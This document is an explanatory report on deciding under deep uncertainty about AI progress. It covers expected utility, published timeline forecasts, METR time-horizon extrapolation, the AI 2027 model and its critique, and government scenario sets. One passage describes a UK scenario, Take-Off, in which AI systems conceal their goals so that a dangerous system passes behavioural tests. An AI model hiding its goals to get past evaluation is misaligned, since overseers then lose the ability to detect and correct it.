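# Deciding under deep uncertainty about AI progress with simplified models of the future

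## Why commitments about AI must be made before the uncertainty is resolved

Decision making under deep uncertainty is a branch of decision analysis for choices where nobody can confidently predict the future, and where the people concerned may disagree about how the world works, how likely each outcome is and which outcomes would be good. Planners have applied its methods mainly to water supply, transport, defence and adaptation to climate change. Governments, companies, funders and individuals face the same kind of problem with artificial intelligence (AI), and most of them approach it with simplified models of the future, such as an extrapolated trend, a few written scenarios or a table of options and results.

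Some commitments must be made before anyone knows how fast AI will advance. A company that trains AI models orders chips, buildings and electricity years before it knows how much its customers will use. A ministry that wants its own body for testing AI systems must find a budget, hire specialists and negotiate access to the models, and it may be several years before anyone relies on the results. A student who begins a five-year doctorate in the autumn of 2026 will finish in 2031. Each of them can lose whether AI advances slowly or fast. The company pays for idle machines if progress is slow and turns customers away if it is fast. The testing body may open too late for the systems that mattered, or spend a decade preparing for systems that never come. The student may graduate into a field that machines have taken over, or may give up a good career for fear of a change that then takes forty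 years.

A commitment about AI has to be made early if it takes years to produce results and nobody can make up the lost time later. The philosopher Toby Ord argues against waiting for clarity in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for Forethought about timelines, meaning a person's probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated threshold. He expects the uncertainty to last until the events themselves arrive, when only blunt and hurried responses will remain, so anyone who waits has in effect chosen one of those. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, draws a comparison with defence planners, who argue about how likely a given war is but prepare for it before they agree. Sarma and colleagues think that workforce adjustments, however, can wait until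 effects on jobs and productivity show up.

### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for situations whose probabilities people know, either from the structure of a game, as in roulette, or from long records, as in fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to get a probability from either source, and economists now call this Knightian uncertainty. A person facing it may still know what could happen and how much each outcome would be worth, but doesn't know how likely each outcome is.

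With deep uncertainty more is missing. By the definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, it exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of these:

1. the right conceptual model of how the main driving forces in a system relate to each other;
2. the probability distributions for the key variables;
3. how to weigh and value the possible outcomes.

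AI progress raises all of these problems. Forecasters disagree about whether AI systems that help with AI research will set off a self-reinforcing acceleration, which is a dispute about the model. They also give different odds for the same event. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecasts may still weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

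### What expected utility asks for

RAND's name for the usual approach is "predict-then-act": first settle what will happen, then work out the best response. The orthodox theory of rational choice is a refined version of this, with a full set of probabilities in place of the single prediction. It ranks options by their expected utility:

EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) × u(a, s)

Here *a* is an option, *s* is a possible state of the world, *p(s)* is the probability of that state, and *u(a, s)* is the payoff, or the value of the option's result in that state. For each option, the decision-maker multiplies every payoff by the probability of its state and adds up the products. The rational choice is the option with the largest sum.

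The arithmetic is trivial, and all the work is in specifying the inputs. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes the inputs as a matrix with a row for each act, a column for each state and a consequence in every cell. Constructing it requires listing all the options worth considering and dividing what might happen into an exhaustive set of states, defined so that the decision-maker can see what each option would lead to. The theory also requires beliefs definite enough to assign a single probability to each state, and preferences definite enough to determine how much better one consequence is than another, not just how they rank.

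Helgeson also mentions that the states should not depend on the acts, a condition that matters a good deal here. A student's choice of career will not change when AI transforms the economy. But orders from the largest buyers of computing capacity help determine how fast AI advances, so a table that treats "fast progress" as independent of what they buy misdescribes their decision.

The student's choice can be modelled with two states, one in which transformative AI arrives within five years and one in which it does not. (Ord uses "transformative AI" loosely for AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.) Suppose that the doctorate has a payoff of V if the student finishes before transformative AI arrives and of nothing otherwise, while a job with immediate results has a payoff of W either way. If *p* is the probability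 of arrival within five years, the doctorate's expected utility is (1 − *p*) × V and the job's is W. The doctorate is the better choice when V is more than 1/(1 − *p*) times W. Ord puts *p* at about one in five, so a completed doctorate only needs to be worth more than about 1.25 times as much as the job.

### Small worlds and the grand world

That calculation left out nearly everything about the student's life. Leonard Savage, the statistician who wrote the best-known axioms for expected utility, thought such omissions unavoidable. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he contrasted the proverbs "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". The first, taken literally, would require a person to choose a single policy at the outset for every contingency in their life, which Savage considered preposterous. People can calculate only in what he called a small world,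 a description coarse enough to handle. Their decisions have effects in the grand world, which contains every distinction that might matter to them.

One state of the small world groups together many states of the grand world. "No transformative AI by 2031" covers futures with steady progress, with a financial crash that halts investment, and with a war over Taiwan. A small-world consequence such as "finishes the doctorate in time" also groups many outcomes, because its value depends on whether anyone is hiring and whether the topic still matters. Using the small world leads to good decisions if its probabilities and payoffs match those the grand world would yield, but nobody can do the grand-world calculation to check. Savage admitted that he had no general criteria for selecting small worlds and suspected that the choice was a matter of judgement and experience.

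Every simplified model of AI progress is a small world in this sense, and its coarseness has both a benefit and a drawback. Helgeson illustrates both with a stylised study of the Boston area's water supply, which reduces the future climate to two states according to whether the existing reservoirs would still meet demand in full with 95 per cent reliability. Scientists can give more credible probabilities for two broad states than for hundreds of detailed ones. But the "too dry" state covers anything from a slight shortfall to a disaster, so no single payoff describes it.

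### How far apart the forecasts are

Many published forecasts could supply a value of *p(s)* for AI progress. Ord gives his own distribution and reports that of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. That group's newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of experts, released its figures in June 2026. The largest sample comes from the research group AI Impacts. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account from Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts analysed the answers of 1,580 published AI researchers.

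| Forecast | Threshold | Central estimate | Range or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, in Forethought, March 2026 | AI able to take over if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Kokotajlo, according to Ord in Forethought | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030, most likely year 2028 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
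| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 | Assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | The authors differ within this range |
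| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | Conditional on arrival before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, from Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 | Answers from December 2024 |
| AI Impacts survey, from Portfolio | Machines could take over every occupation | 50% chance by 2098 | Answers from December 2024 |

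Part of the spread comes from the thresholds. An AI company could prefer automated researchers to human ones well before technological progress doubles worldwide, so 2027 and 2038 are dates for different events. Wording alone can also move a date by decades. The two survey questions sound much alike, but their answers are 56 years apart, and the survey team is unsure why. The Forecasting Research Institute's median would be later than 2050 if it did not exclude every future in which such AI fails to arrive this century. The survey's answers were more than eighteen months old on publication, only about one researcher in ten had replied, and the sample probably included too few staff of the leading AI companies.

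Shared definitions would narrow the gap but not close it. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Individual forecasters are also uncertain. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms and finds a 28 per cent chance of arrival in the present term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after and 24 per cent later still. A planner who acted only on the most likely term would ignore nearly two thirds of the probability.

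A dispute in November 2026 shows how little one new measurement can settle. METR, a non-profit AI evaluator, sent four researchers to the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports their finding that the models' combined test score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the extra speed by October 2026 to AI, but called this a guess. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The same article describes research by OpenAI, with richer data, that found only a small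 increase on a similar measure.

Lifland and colleagues name the METR report as the main reason for their new dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Ramez Naam disagrees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that AI systems manage far shorter tasks in the everyday work of OpenAI and Google than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail, so the two sides are largely looking at different companies.

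The forecasters' past record does not settle the matter either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had greatly underestimated progress, AI experts had somewhat underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. This is a good reason not to dismiss the early dates, but it is weak evidence about 2038 or 2050.

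### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief to be revised as evidence comes in, have a serious objection to the idea that probabilities can be missing. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Savage each argued that a person with coherent preferences among bets behaves as if she had assigned probabilities, whether or not she writes them down. If her implied odds are inconsistent, an opponent can offer her a set of bets that loses her money whatever happens. The student who enrols has acted as though V/W exceeded 1/(1 − p). On this view, she would do better to state *p* and examine it, as Ord does even though he stresses deep uncertainty.

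The objection largely succeeds for one person deciding alone. But deep uncertainty in RAND's sense can exist even when everyone has a probability estimate, because the parties' estimates differ or may change before the commitment ends. A ministry, for example, has to justify its testing body to a parliament whose members hold different priors (the probabilities they start from before new evidence arrives), and an official's private estimate of 20 per cent carries no authority with them.

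The AI Futures Project has been unusually open about its revisions, so its record is a fair test of how stable forecasts of AI progress are. In December 2025 the group replaced its model with the *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had. By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this threshold when it would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the revision to new measurements and to a change of judgement about how capable such a system would have to be. In August the group's dates barely moved and its confidence rose a little. In November Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from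 about 2030 to 2027.

Beliefs should change when evidence arrives, as a Bayesian would point out, but these changes were only in part revisions within a fixed model. Even the most aggressive version of the group's August model had given a probability of less than 4 per cent to the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report three months later. They looked for the model's mistake and reached no firm conclusion. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had already conceded that people disagree strongly about the shape of the underlying growth curve, and that the choice of shape can change the predictions greatly. A Bayesian can also assign probabilities to rival models, but only to those that somebody has thought of.

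The student's decision depends on which forecast is used. With Ord's one-in-five chance, the doctorate had to be worth 1.25 times as much as the job. If AI able to automate all white-collar work would wipe out the doctorate's value, and its chance of arriving before 2028 is the 35 to 65 per cent that Lifland and colleagues give, the doctorate must be worth between 1.5 and 2.9 times as much. The student would then still have three more years of study in which the same thing could happen. Ord remarks that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, so the doctorate may still be the right choice, but that now depends on how good the alternative is. In the same thezvi post, Mowshowitz asks for plans that do not rest on any one of these dates. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback should the decisive events come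 later.

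## Turning trends in AI progress into dates

The student's choice depended on the probability that AI would make the doctorate worthless before graduation. To estimate such a probability, forecasters can build a trajectory model, a simplified model that turns assumptions about AI progress into dates or capability levels. They start with a quantity that has been measured for several years and choose a threshold, the level at which the event in question would have happened. Next they choose the shape of the curve between today's level and the threshold. Because the inputs are uncertain, they give most of them a probability distribution instead of a single value. A computer draws one value for every input, calculates when the resulting curve crosses the threshold, and repeats this thousands of times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. If 30 per cent of the runs cross the threshold before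 2028, the model's probability that the event happens before then is 30 per cent.

Forecasters usually extrapolate METR's time horizon, the task length at which an AI model's success rate drops to 50 or 80 per cent. METR measures length by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs AI models on the same tasks. Test scores stop at 100 per cent, but tasks can always get longer, so forecasters can extend the trend as far as they like.

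### A constant doubling time

In the simplest model the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and the waiting time is

T = d × log₂(H\*/H₀)

Here *d* is the doubling time, *H₀* is today's horizon and *H\** is the threshold. The logarithm counts the doublings still to come.

METR puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate. Suppose the event of interest is an AI that completes projects of one work-year, or 2,000 hours. That threshold is 167 times today's level, or about 7.4 doublings away. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives several doubling times, depending on how far back the trend line starts. The table also shows results for thresholds of a work-month and ten work-years.

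| Trend line since | Doubling time | Wait for 160 hours | Wait for 2,000 hours | Wait for 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.8 years |
| 2019 | 196 days | 2.0 years | 4.0 years | 5.7 years |

Counted from February 2026, the one-year threshold falls in late 2027, autumn 2028 or early 2030, depending on the doubling time. These dates only illustrate the formula. The doubling times predate a March 2026 correction in which METR lowered its values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR also says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026), so about seven of the 7.4 doublings are in a range that nobody can yet measure well.

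The formula is still useful for finding out which errors matter. If today's horizon is 20 per cent lower than METR estimated, the wait grows by a third of a doubling, or one to two months. A threshold ten times as high adds 3.3 doublings, or 10 to 21 months. Requiring 80 per cent reliability instead of 50 cuts the measured horizon to about a fifth, which adds 7 to 15 months. The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so using the longest of the three doubling times instead of the shortest more than doubles it, although all three come from the same data.

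### The AI 2027 timelines model

The forecast behind the scenario *AI 2027* added several parts to this formula. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, asked when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". By their definition the company could use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. They assumed no large catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption of supply chains. Their simpler version, the time-horizon extension, had these inputs:

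| Input | Lifland: median (80% interval) | Jurkovic: median (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in early 2025, at 80% reliability | 15 minutes, fixed | same |
| Horizon that a superhuman coder needs | 10 work-years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 work-months (16 hours to 2 work-years) |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | same |
| Chance that doublings get shorter / stay constant / get longer | 45% / 45% / 10% | 40% / 50% / 10% |
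| Extra time to make the system fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | same |
| Lead of a company's internal models over its public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6), subtracted | same |

The 4.5-month doubling time is a compromise between several estimates. METR's data gave about 7 months for the whole period since 2019 and 3.5 months for the period since the start of 2024, though the 3.5-month figure is based on only a few models. Another coding benchmark gave 2.5 months.

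The two thresholds differ by a factor of 80. Lifland thought that being able to do six months of real work would be enough to write software for an AI company. He raised the figure to ten years because METR's tasks come with clearer instructions and quicker feedback than work in a company, and because the people METR timed were neither the very best nor familiar with the code. Jurkovic pointed out that those people would score a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might outperform human coders long before it could handle ten-year tasks.

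The simulation also includes a feedback loop, in which algorithms improve faster as AI systems take over more research work. Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic's was 5.5 times. They put the speed-up from existing AI tools at roughly 10 per cent, and the simulation raised it gradually from there. The speed-up applied to only half of AI progress, because the other half came from more computing power. With everything included, both forecasters' medians fell in 2027, with 80 per cent intervals of 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic.

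Lifland put more weight on a second version. It started from the date at which AI would match the best human experts on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and added the months needed to close the remaining gaps, such as working in very large codebases or without automatic tests. Lifland's median guesses for the gaps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress, and those of professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch add up to about 75. The resulting median dates were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Even with the model's structure unchanged, different guesses moved its output by about five years. FutureSearch then added about another year by hand because, as *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* explains, governments might intervene, and the leading companies might stumble or not give coding full priority.

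### Doublings that get shorter

Forecasters call growth "superexponential" when each doubling takes less time than the last. Lifland and Jurkovic used a version in which each takes 10 per cent less. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, the time for *n* doublings is a geometric series:

Tₙ = d + dr + dr² + … + drⁿ⁻¹ = d × (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

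As *n* grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the sum approaches d/(1 − r). With *r* = 0.9, this limit is ten times the first doubling time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so a curve that starts in March 2025 reaches an infinite horizon in December 2028.

This curve and a plain exponential give very different waits. The waits below use the medians in the table above and leave out the research speed-up and the two final adjustments.

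| Threshold | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic's, 1.5 work-months | 45 months | 29 months |
| Lifland's, 10 work-years | 73 months | 37 months |

The disagreement about how capable a superhuman coder must be moves the forecast date by 28 months on the exponential curve, but by less than eight on the superexponential one, because late doublings there take almost no time. The choice of threshold therefore matters little to someone who believes progress is superexponential.

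The original case for the steeper curve rested on little evidence. METR's trend had sped up since 2024, but only a few models showed the speedup. Lifland and Jurkovic also thought that moving from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step, at least for people, than moving from one-day to two-day tasks.

### titotal's critique and the replies

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) conceded several errors but defended the superexponential curve, and said they should have given it a probability of more than 45 per cent.

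Their main argument starts from an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length. Its horizon would be infinite, because there would be no task length at which it starts to fail. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if companies can build such a system with a finite amount of effective compute (computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms), the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They add that long tasks depend on a small set of skills, such as planning, splitting up work and noticing mistakes, which carry over from one long task to another better than specialised knowledge does.

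This makes an eventual acceleration plausible, provided that a horizon measures how long a person would need and not some deeper kind of difficulty. It supports an acceleration that starts at 15 minutes much more weakly. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, though they think this unlikely. Lifland also wrote down how hard successive doublings seemed to him before checking what that meant for the curve. His answers implied that the model's curve was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones.

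titotal's most striking objection is that the starting horizon does not appear in d/(1 − r). Replace 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, and the curve still goes to infinity on the same day. Lifland and Kokotajlo answer that anyone who lowers the horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, since the ease of doubling depends on how capable the systems already are and not on the calendar. That resolves the paradox. But it also means that the horizon and the doubling time are not separate inputs, which is how the April code had treated them.

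Neither the 15-minute starting point nor the 10 per cent shrinkage had error bars. This matters little for the starting point, as the simple formula shows, but it looks serious for the shrinkage. The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months at 10 per cent, but after 56 months at 8 per cent and 30 months at 15 per cent. In a May 2025 update, after comments from another critic, Peter Johnson, Lifland gave the shrinkage rate a distribution. The median moved by only about a month, though that doesn't show how much the tails moved.

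titotal also ran the equations backwards. For earlier years they implied that AI tools had made researchers slower than having no AI at all. The cause was a bug in how the code filled in the years before the superhuman coder. Halfway there, it took the geometric mean of the two speed multipliers, 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. Correcting this moved the median nine months later. The repaired superexponential curve also matched past horizons quite well, but Lifland and Kokotajlo call that luck, because they had not run the check before publishing.

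Fixing bugs in the model cannot answer titotal's objection that very different curves fit METR's data. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, and both passed close to the points. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months by then. titotal then compared the second curve with five others, each with its own explanation of the data and some with an excuse for ignoring part of it. Under the six curves, the superhuman coder arrives anywhere from within a year to about ten years away, or never. Lifland and Kokotajlo agree with this part of the critique and say it would have suited their own blog. They reply that forecasters have to weigh the possible shapes by argument anyway, and that a model at least makes the weights visible. The 45 per cent given to the steep curve is therefore a judgement that METR's measurements did little to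 determine.

The remaining complaints were about presentation. The forecast included an S-shaped curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used the forecasters' own guesses for the date instead of the curve's. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they had published those guesses, but agreed that the whole step had little purpose. A widely shared graph of the AI 2027 trajectory did not come from the model, and the code that drew it had a separate bug. Lifland and Kokotajlo apologised for the graph and paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

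Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 per cent. The largest single change, 13 months, came from the May update. The original model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research once, progress would stay twice as fast for good. In the update, each further step of progress requires doubling the total research effort so far, as one would expect if good ideas get harder to find. A volunteer did this adversarial testing in their spare time. Sarma and colleagues want institutions independent of the AI companies to do it routinely for influential models, as happens with climate models.

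### The AI Futures Model

The successor that the AI Futures Project published in December 2025 still uses the METR trend, but to determine how much effective compute an automated coder would require. A separate part of the model uses the leading company's computing power, human researchers, AI systems and capacity to run experiments to calculate how quickly effective compute grows. Growth can therefore slow when chips, money or recruits run short, and speed up when AI does more of the research.

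Coding is the first of the model's three stages. In the second, AI systems acquire "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from the results, until they match the best human researcher. In the third, they improve themselves without human help. Whether this sets off an explosion depends mainly on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs, better taste alone is not enough, and each doubling of research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the one before, though the doublings get faster in 38 per cent of his simulations.

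For the superhuman coder, a run with all inputs at Lifland's medians gave January 2027 in the old model (on its superexponential curve) and December 2031 in the new one. The AI Futures Project divides the five years roughly as follows:

- two years because AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated, owing to diminishing returns and to lower estimates of the speed-up (the bug explains about half of that lowering);
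- one year because computing power and staff grow more slowly;
- one year because experiments, and not only labour, now limit progress;
- one year for updated parameters, mostly those that govern the time horizon.

Only the last item has much to do with new measurements, and the group says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did. Lifland's own median for the full automation of coding was mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, mainly because he allowed for mistakes that nobody had found yet. His 80 per cent interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085. He had made the same kind of allowance with the old model and later thought it had helped.

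The 2026 updates moved the dates earlier again. April's revision changed both the trend and the threshold. November's relied mainly on METR's combined test score and no longer used a time horizon. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less stopped measuring horizons by 2027, because long tasks are so expensive to build and to time people on. By May 2026, the strongest models had already reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

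### Models built on computing power

Before METR's data existed, forecasters mostly asked how much computing power it would take to match a brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain in operations per second and predicted human-level AI by 2010, a date he later moved to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's *biological anchors* report (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and projected when someone could afford it, given cheaper hardware, larger budgets and better algorithms. Her median date for AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

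Horizons already played a part in that report, and AI Futures Project says in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that it knows of no earlier discussion of them. Cotra used the word for the amount of data a system must process before it is clear whether a change has made it better or worse. A longer horizon meant that training required more compute, which delayed the forecast date. In the later models, the horizon is a measured result that rises over time.

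Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published its GATE model in 2025. GATE also derives the required computing power from comparisons with the brain, but places the calculation inside a model of the whole economy. Investment buys computing power, which lets AI take over a growing share of tasks. This raises output, and some of the extra output goes into more computing power. Cotra's projection of AI spending was an input to her model, whereas GATE calculates how much investment would be worthwhile given the returns expected later, so spending can far exceed what AI has earned. With its median settings, GATE projects AI that can do almost everything in 2034.

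These models use quantities such as chips and dollars, which people can count more reliably than they can time a six-month task. Their weak point is the computing requirement, since nobody has shown that AI needs about as much computation as a brain. They are also sensitive to their inputs. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, a forerunner of GATE, originally gave a date of about 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with the faster growth in computing power and algorithms since then.

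### The assumptions that move the dates most

The changes described so far, together with a few others that the forecasters tested, give a rough ranking.

| Change in one assumption | Model | Effect on the median or central date |
|---|---|---|
| Today's horizon 20% lower | Simple formula | 1 to 2 months later |
| Speed-up bug corrected | AI 2027, time-horizon version | 9 months later |
| Threshold ten times as high | Simple formula | 10 to 21 months later |
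| Diminishing returns to research included | AI 2027, time-horizon version | 13 months later |
| Exponential curve instead of superexponential | AI 2027, time-horizon version | 20 months later |
| Exponential curve instead of superexponential | AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's inputs | 5 years later, in 2034 |
| Exponential curve with a 4-month doubling time | AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's inputs | 1 year later, in 2030 |

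Today's horizon is the best-measured input, but it affects the forecast date least. The shape of the curve affects the date most, though its effect depends on the doubling time. A fast exponential gives nearly the same date as Kokotajlo's preferred superexponential. Kokotajlo suspects that the fast doublings since 2024 came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. He also suspects that companies cannot keep expanding it at that pace. If he is right, the slower exponential is the better guide to the years ahead, unless the curve bends upwards for other reasons.

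The threshold is almost as large a source of uncertainty. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he did not know whether an automated coder would need an 80 per cent horizon of one month or of a hundred years. Those are about ten doublings apart, which would take 2.5 years at METR's fastest rate and 5.5 at its slowest. More measurements of today's models would narrow down the rate, but they cannot show how long a horizon AI would need to replace a company's engineers.

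## Planning with scenarios

Even if a ministry knew when coding would be fully automated, it would not know what its testing body would have to test, who would own the systems, or whether the owners would let inspectors in. Planners approach such questions with scenarios, which are internally consistent descriptions of possible futures. They use scenarios to test plans, not as predictions.

The method goes back to the 1950s, when Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wrote out imaginary sequences of events that could lead to nuclear war and called them "scenarios", a term he borrowed from film-making. Pierre Wack and Ted Newland later developed the method at Royal Dutch Shell. Their scenarios of the early 1970s included a sudden rise in the oil price, so Shell's managers had already thought about such a shock when one came in October 1973. Much of the method's reputation is based on that episode,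 but a single success with no comparison group is weak evidence that the method works.

### How planners build a set

Planners begin by listing the forces that could shape the future, such as the price of chips, regulation or public opinion. They drop the forces that barely affect the decision. Forces that matter but are fairly predictable, such as the number of people of working age in 2030, go into every scenario. The rest, which matter and are hard to predict, are the critical uncertainties. Planners combine the possible outcomes of these uncertainties to get the scenarios, so two uncertainties with two outcomes each give four. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy*, for example, crosses AI advancement with talent development to get four versions of the labour market in 2030.

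The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of uncertainties, so planners have to discard most of them. *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) describes how British officials did this in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They settled on five critical uncertainties: AI capability, access to AI, its safety, how widely people use it, and geopolitics. For each, they defined two opposite, plausible extremes, which gave 2⁵, or 32, combinations. The team checked each extreme against all the others and eliminated combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the team wrote those out as narratives.

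This is a good way to choose test cases, but because the scenarios are chosen for diversity rather than likelihood, their number is no guide to probability. A planner would be wrong to give each scenario a 20 per cent chance just because there are five.

The last step is to test plans against each scenario. Suppose the ministry wants its testing body to rely on access agreements with a handful of leading companies. In Open Frontier, a scenario in the 2026 edition, AI progress slows, but many companies and countries reach the frontier, and models that anyone can download are almost as good as proprietary ones. The agreements would cover only a small part of what people use. In Take-Off, the fastest scenario, AI systems conceal their goals, so a dangerous system might pass a test that only observes its behaviour. The ministry would have missed both weaknesses if it had varied only the date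 when advanced AI arrives.

### The OECD, British and IMF scenarios

Three institutions published sets of scenarios in the first half of 2026, and they disagree about what to vary. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, varies only AI capability. The paper draws on a literature review, interviews with nine technical experts and extrapolated trends in several kinds of task, using evidence up to October 2025. It describes four paths, each with a narrative, arguments for and against its plausibility, and scores from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, from language to robotics. For software, each path also has a simple rule for how METR's time horizon grows.

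| Path | Rule for the time horizon | Horizon in mid-2030, at 50% reliability | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | A doubling every 7 months | 24 days | Moore's law |
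| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing since 2000 |

Hobbs and colleagues define a month as 43,830 minutes, which includes nights and weekends. By that definition, a 24-day task takes 576 hours of work, or more than three months at a full-time job.

The lowest path, in which progress stalls, is already out of date on this measure. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, is about three times that path's figure for 2030. Progress could still stall, but a planner testing for that should now assume a higher plateau. The top path is loosely defined. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10 per cent figure "relatively arbitrary" and calculate that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30 per cent faster, in 2034 if it were 3 per cent faster, and in 2037 with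 no acceleration.

They assign no probabilities because they consider the uncertainty too great. But the experts they interviewed mostly expected performance in 2030 to be in line with the "slows" and "continues" paths, though all thought a wide range plausible. A planner who treats the four paths as equally likely ignores this evidence about their likelihood.

The British scenarios describe societies as well as AI systems. The 2026 edition separates job losses from adoption, bringing the number of uncertainties to six, and scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on every one. Two of the five scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, have the lowest score for capability, though even that means AI well beyond today's. Slow Burn scores 4 for security, but Open Frontier scores only 2 because powerful models are widely available and attackers generally outpace defenders. Slower progress is therefore not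 automatically safer, which a model with capability as its only variable could not have shown. All five scenarios leave out intervention by the British government so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes.

The Government Office for Science says that likelihood was outside the scope of the exercise, but its report still implies that some scenarios are more likely than others. In the summary of findings, it expects a few companies to keep dominating development of the most advanced AI up to 2030. Anyone who accepts that has a reason to think the Open Frontier scenario is less likely than the others.

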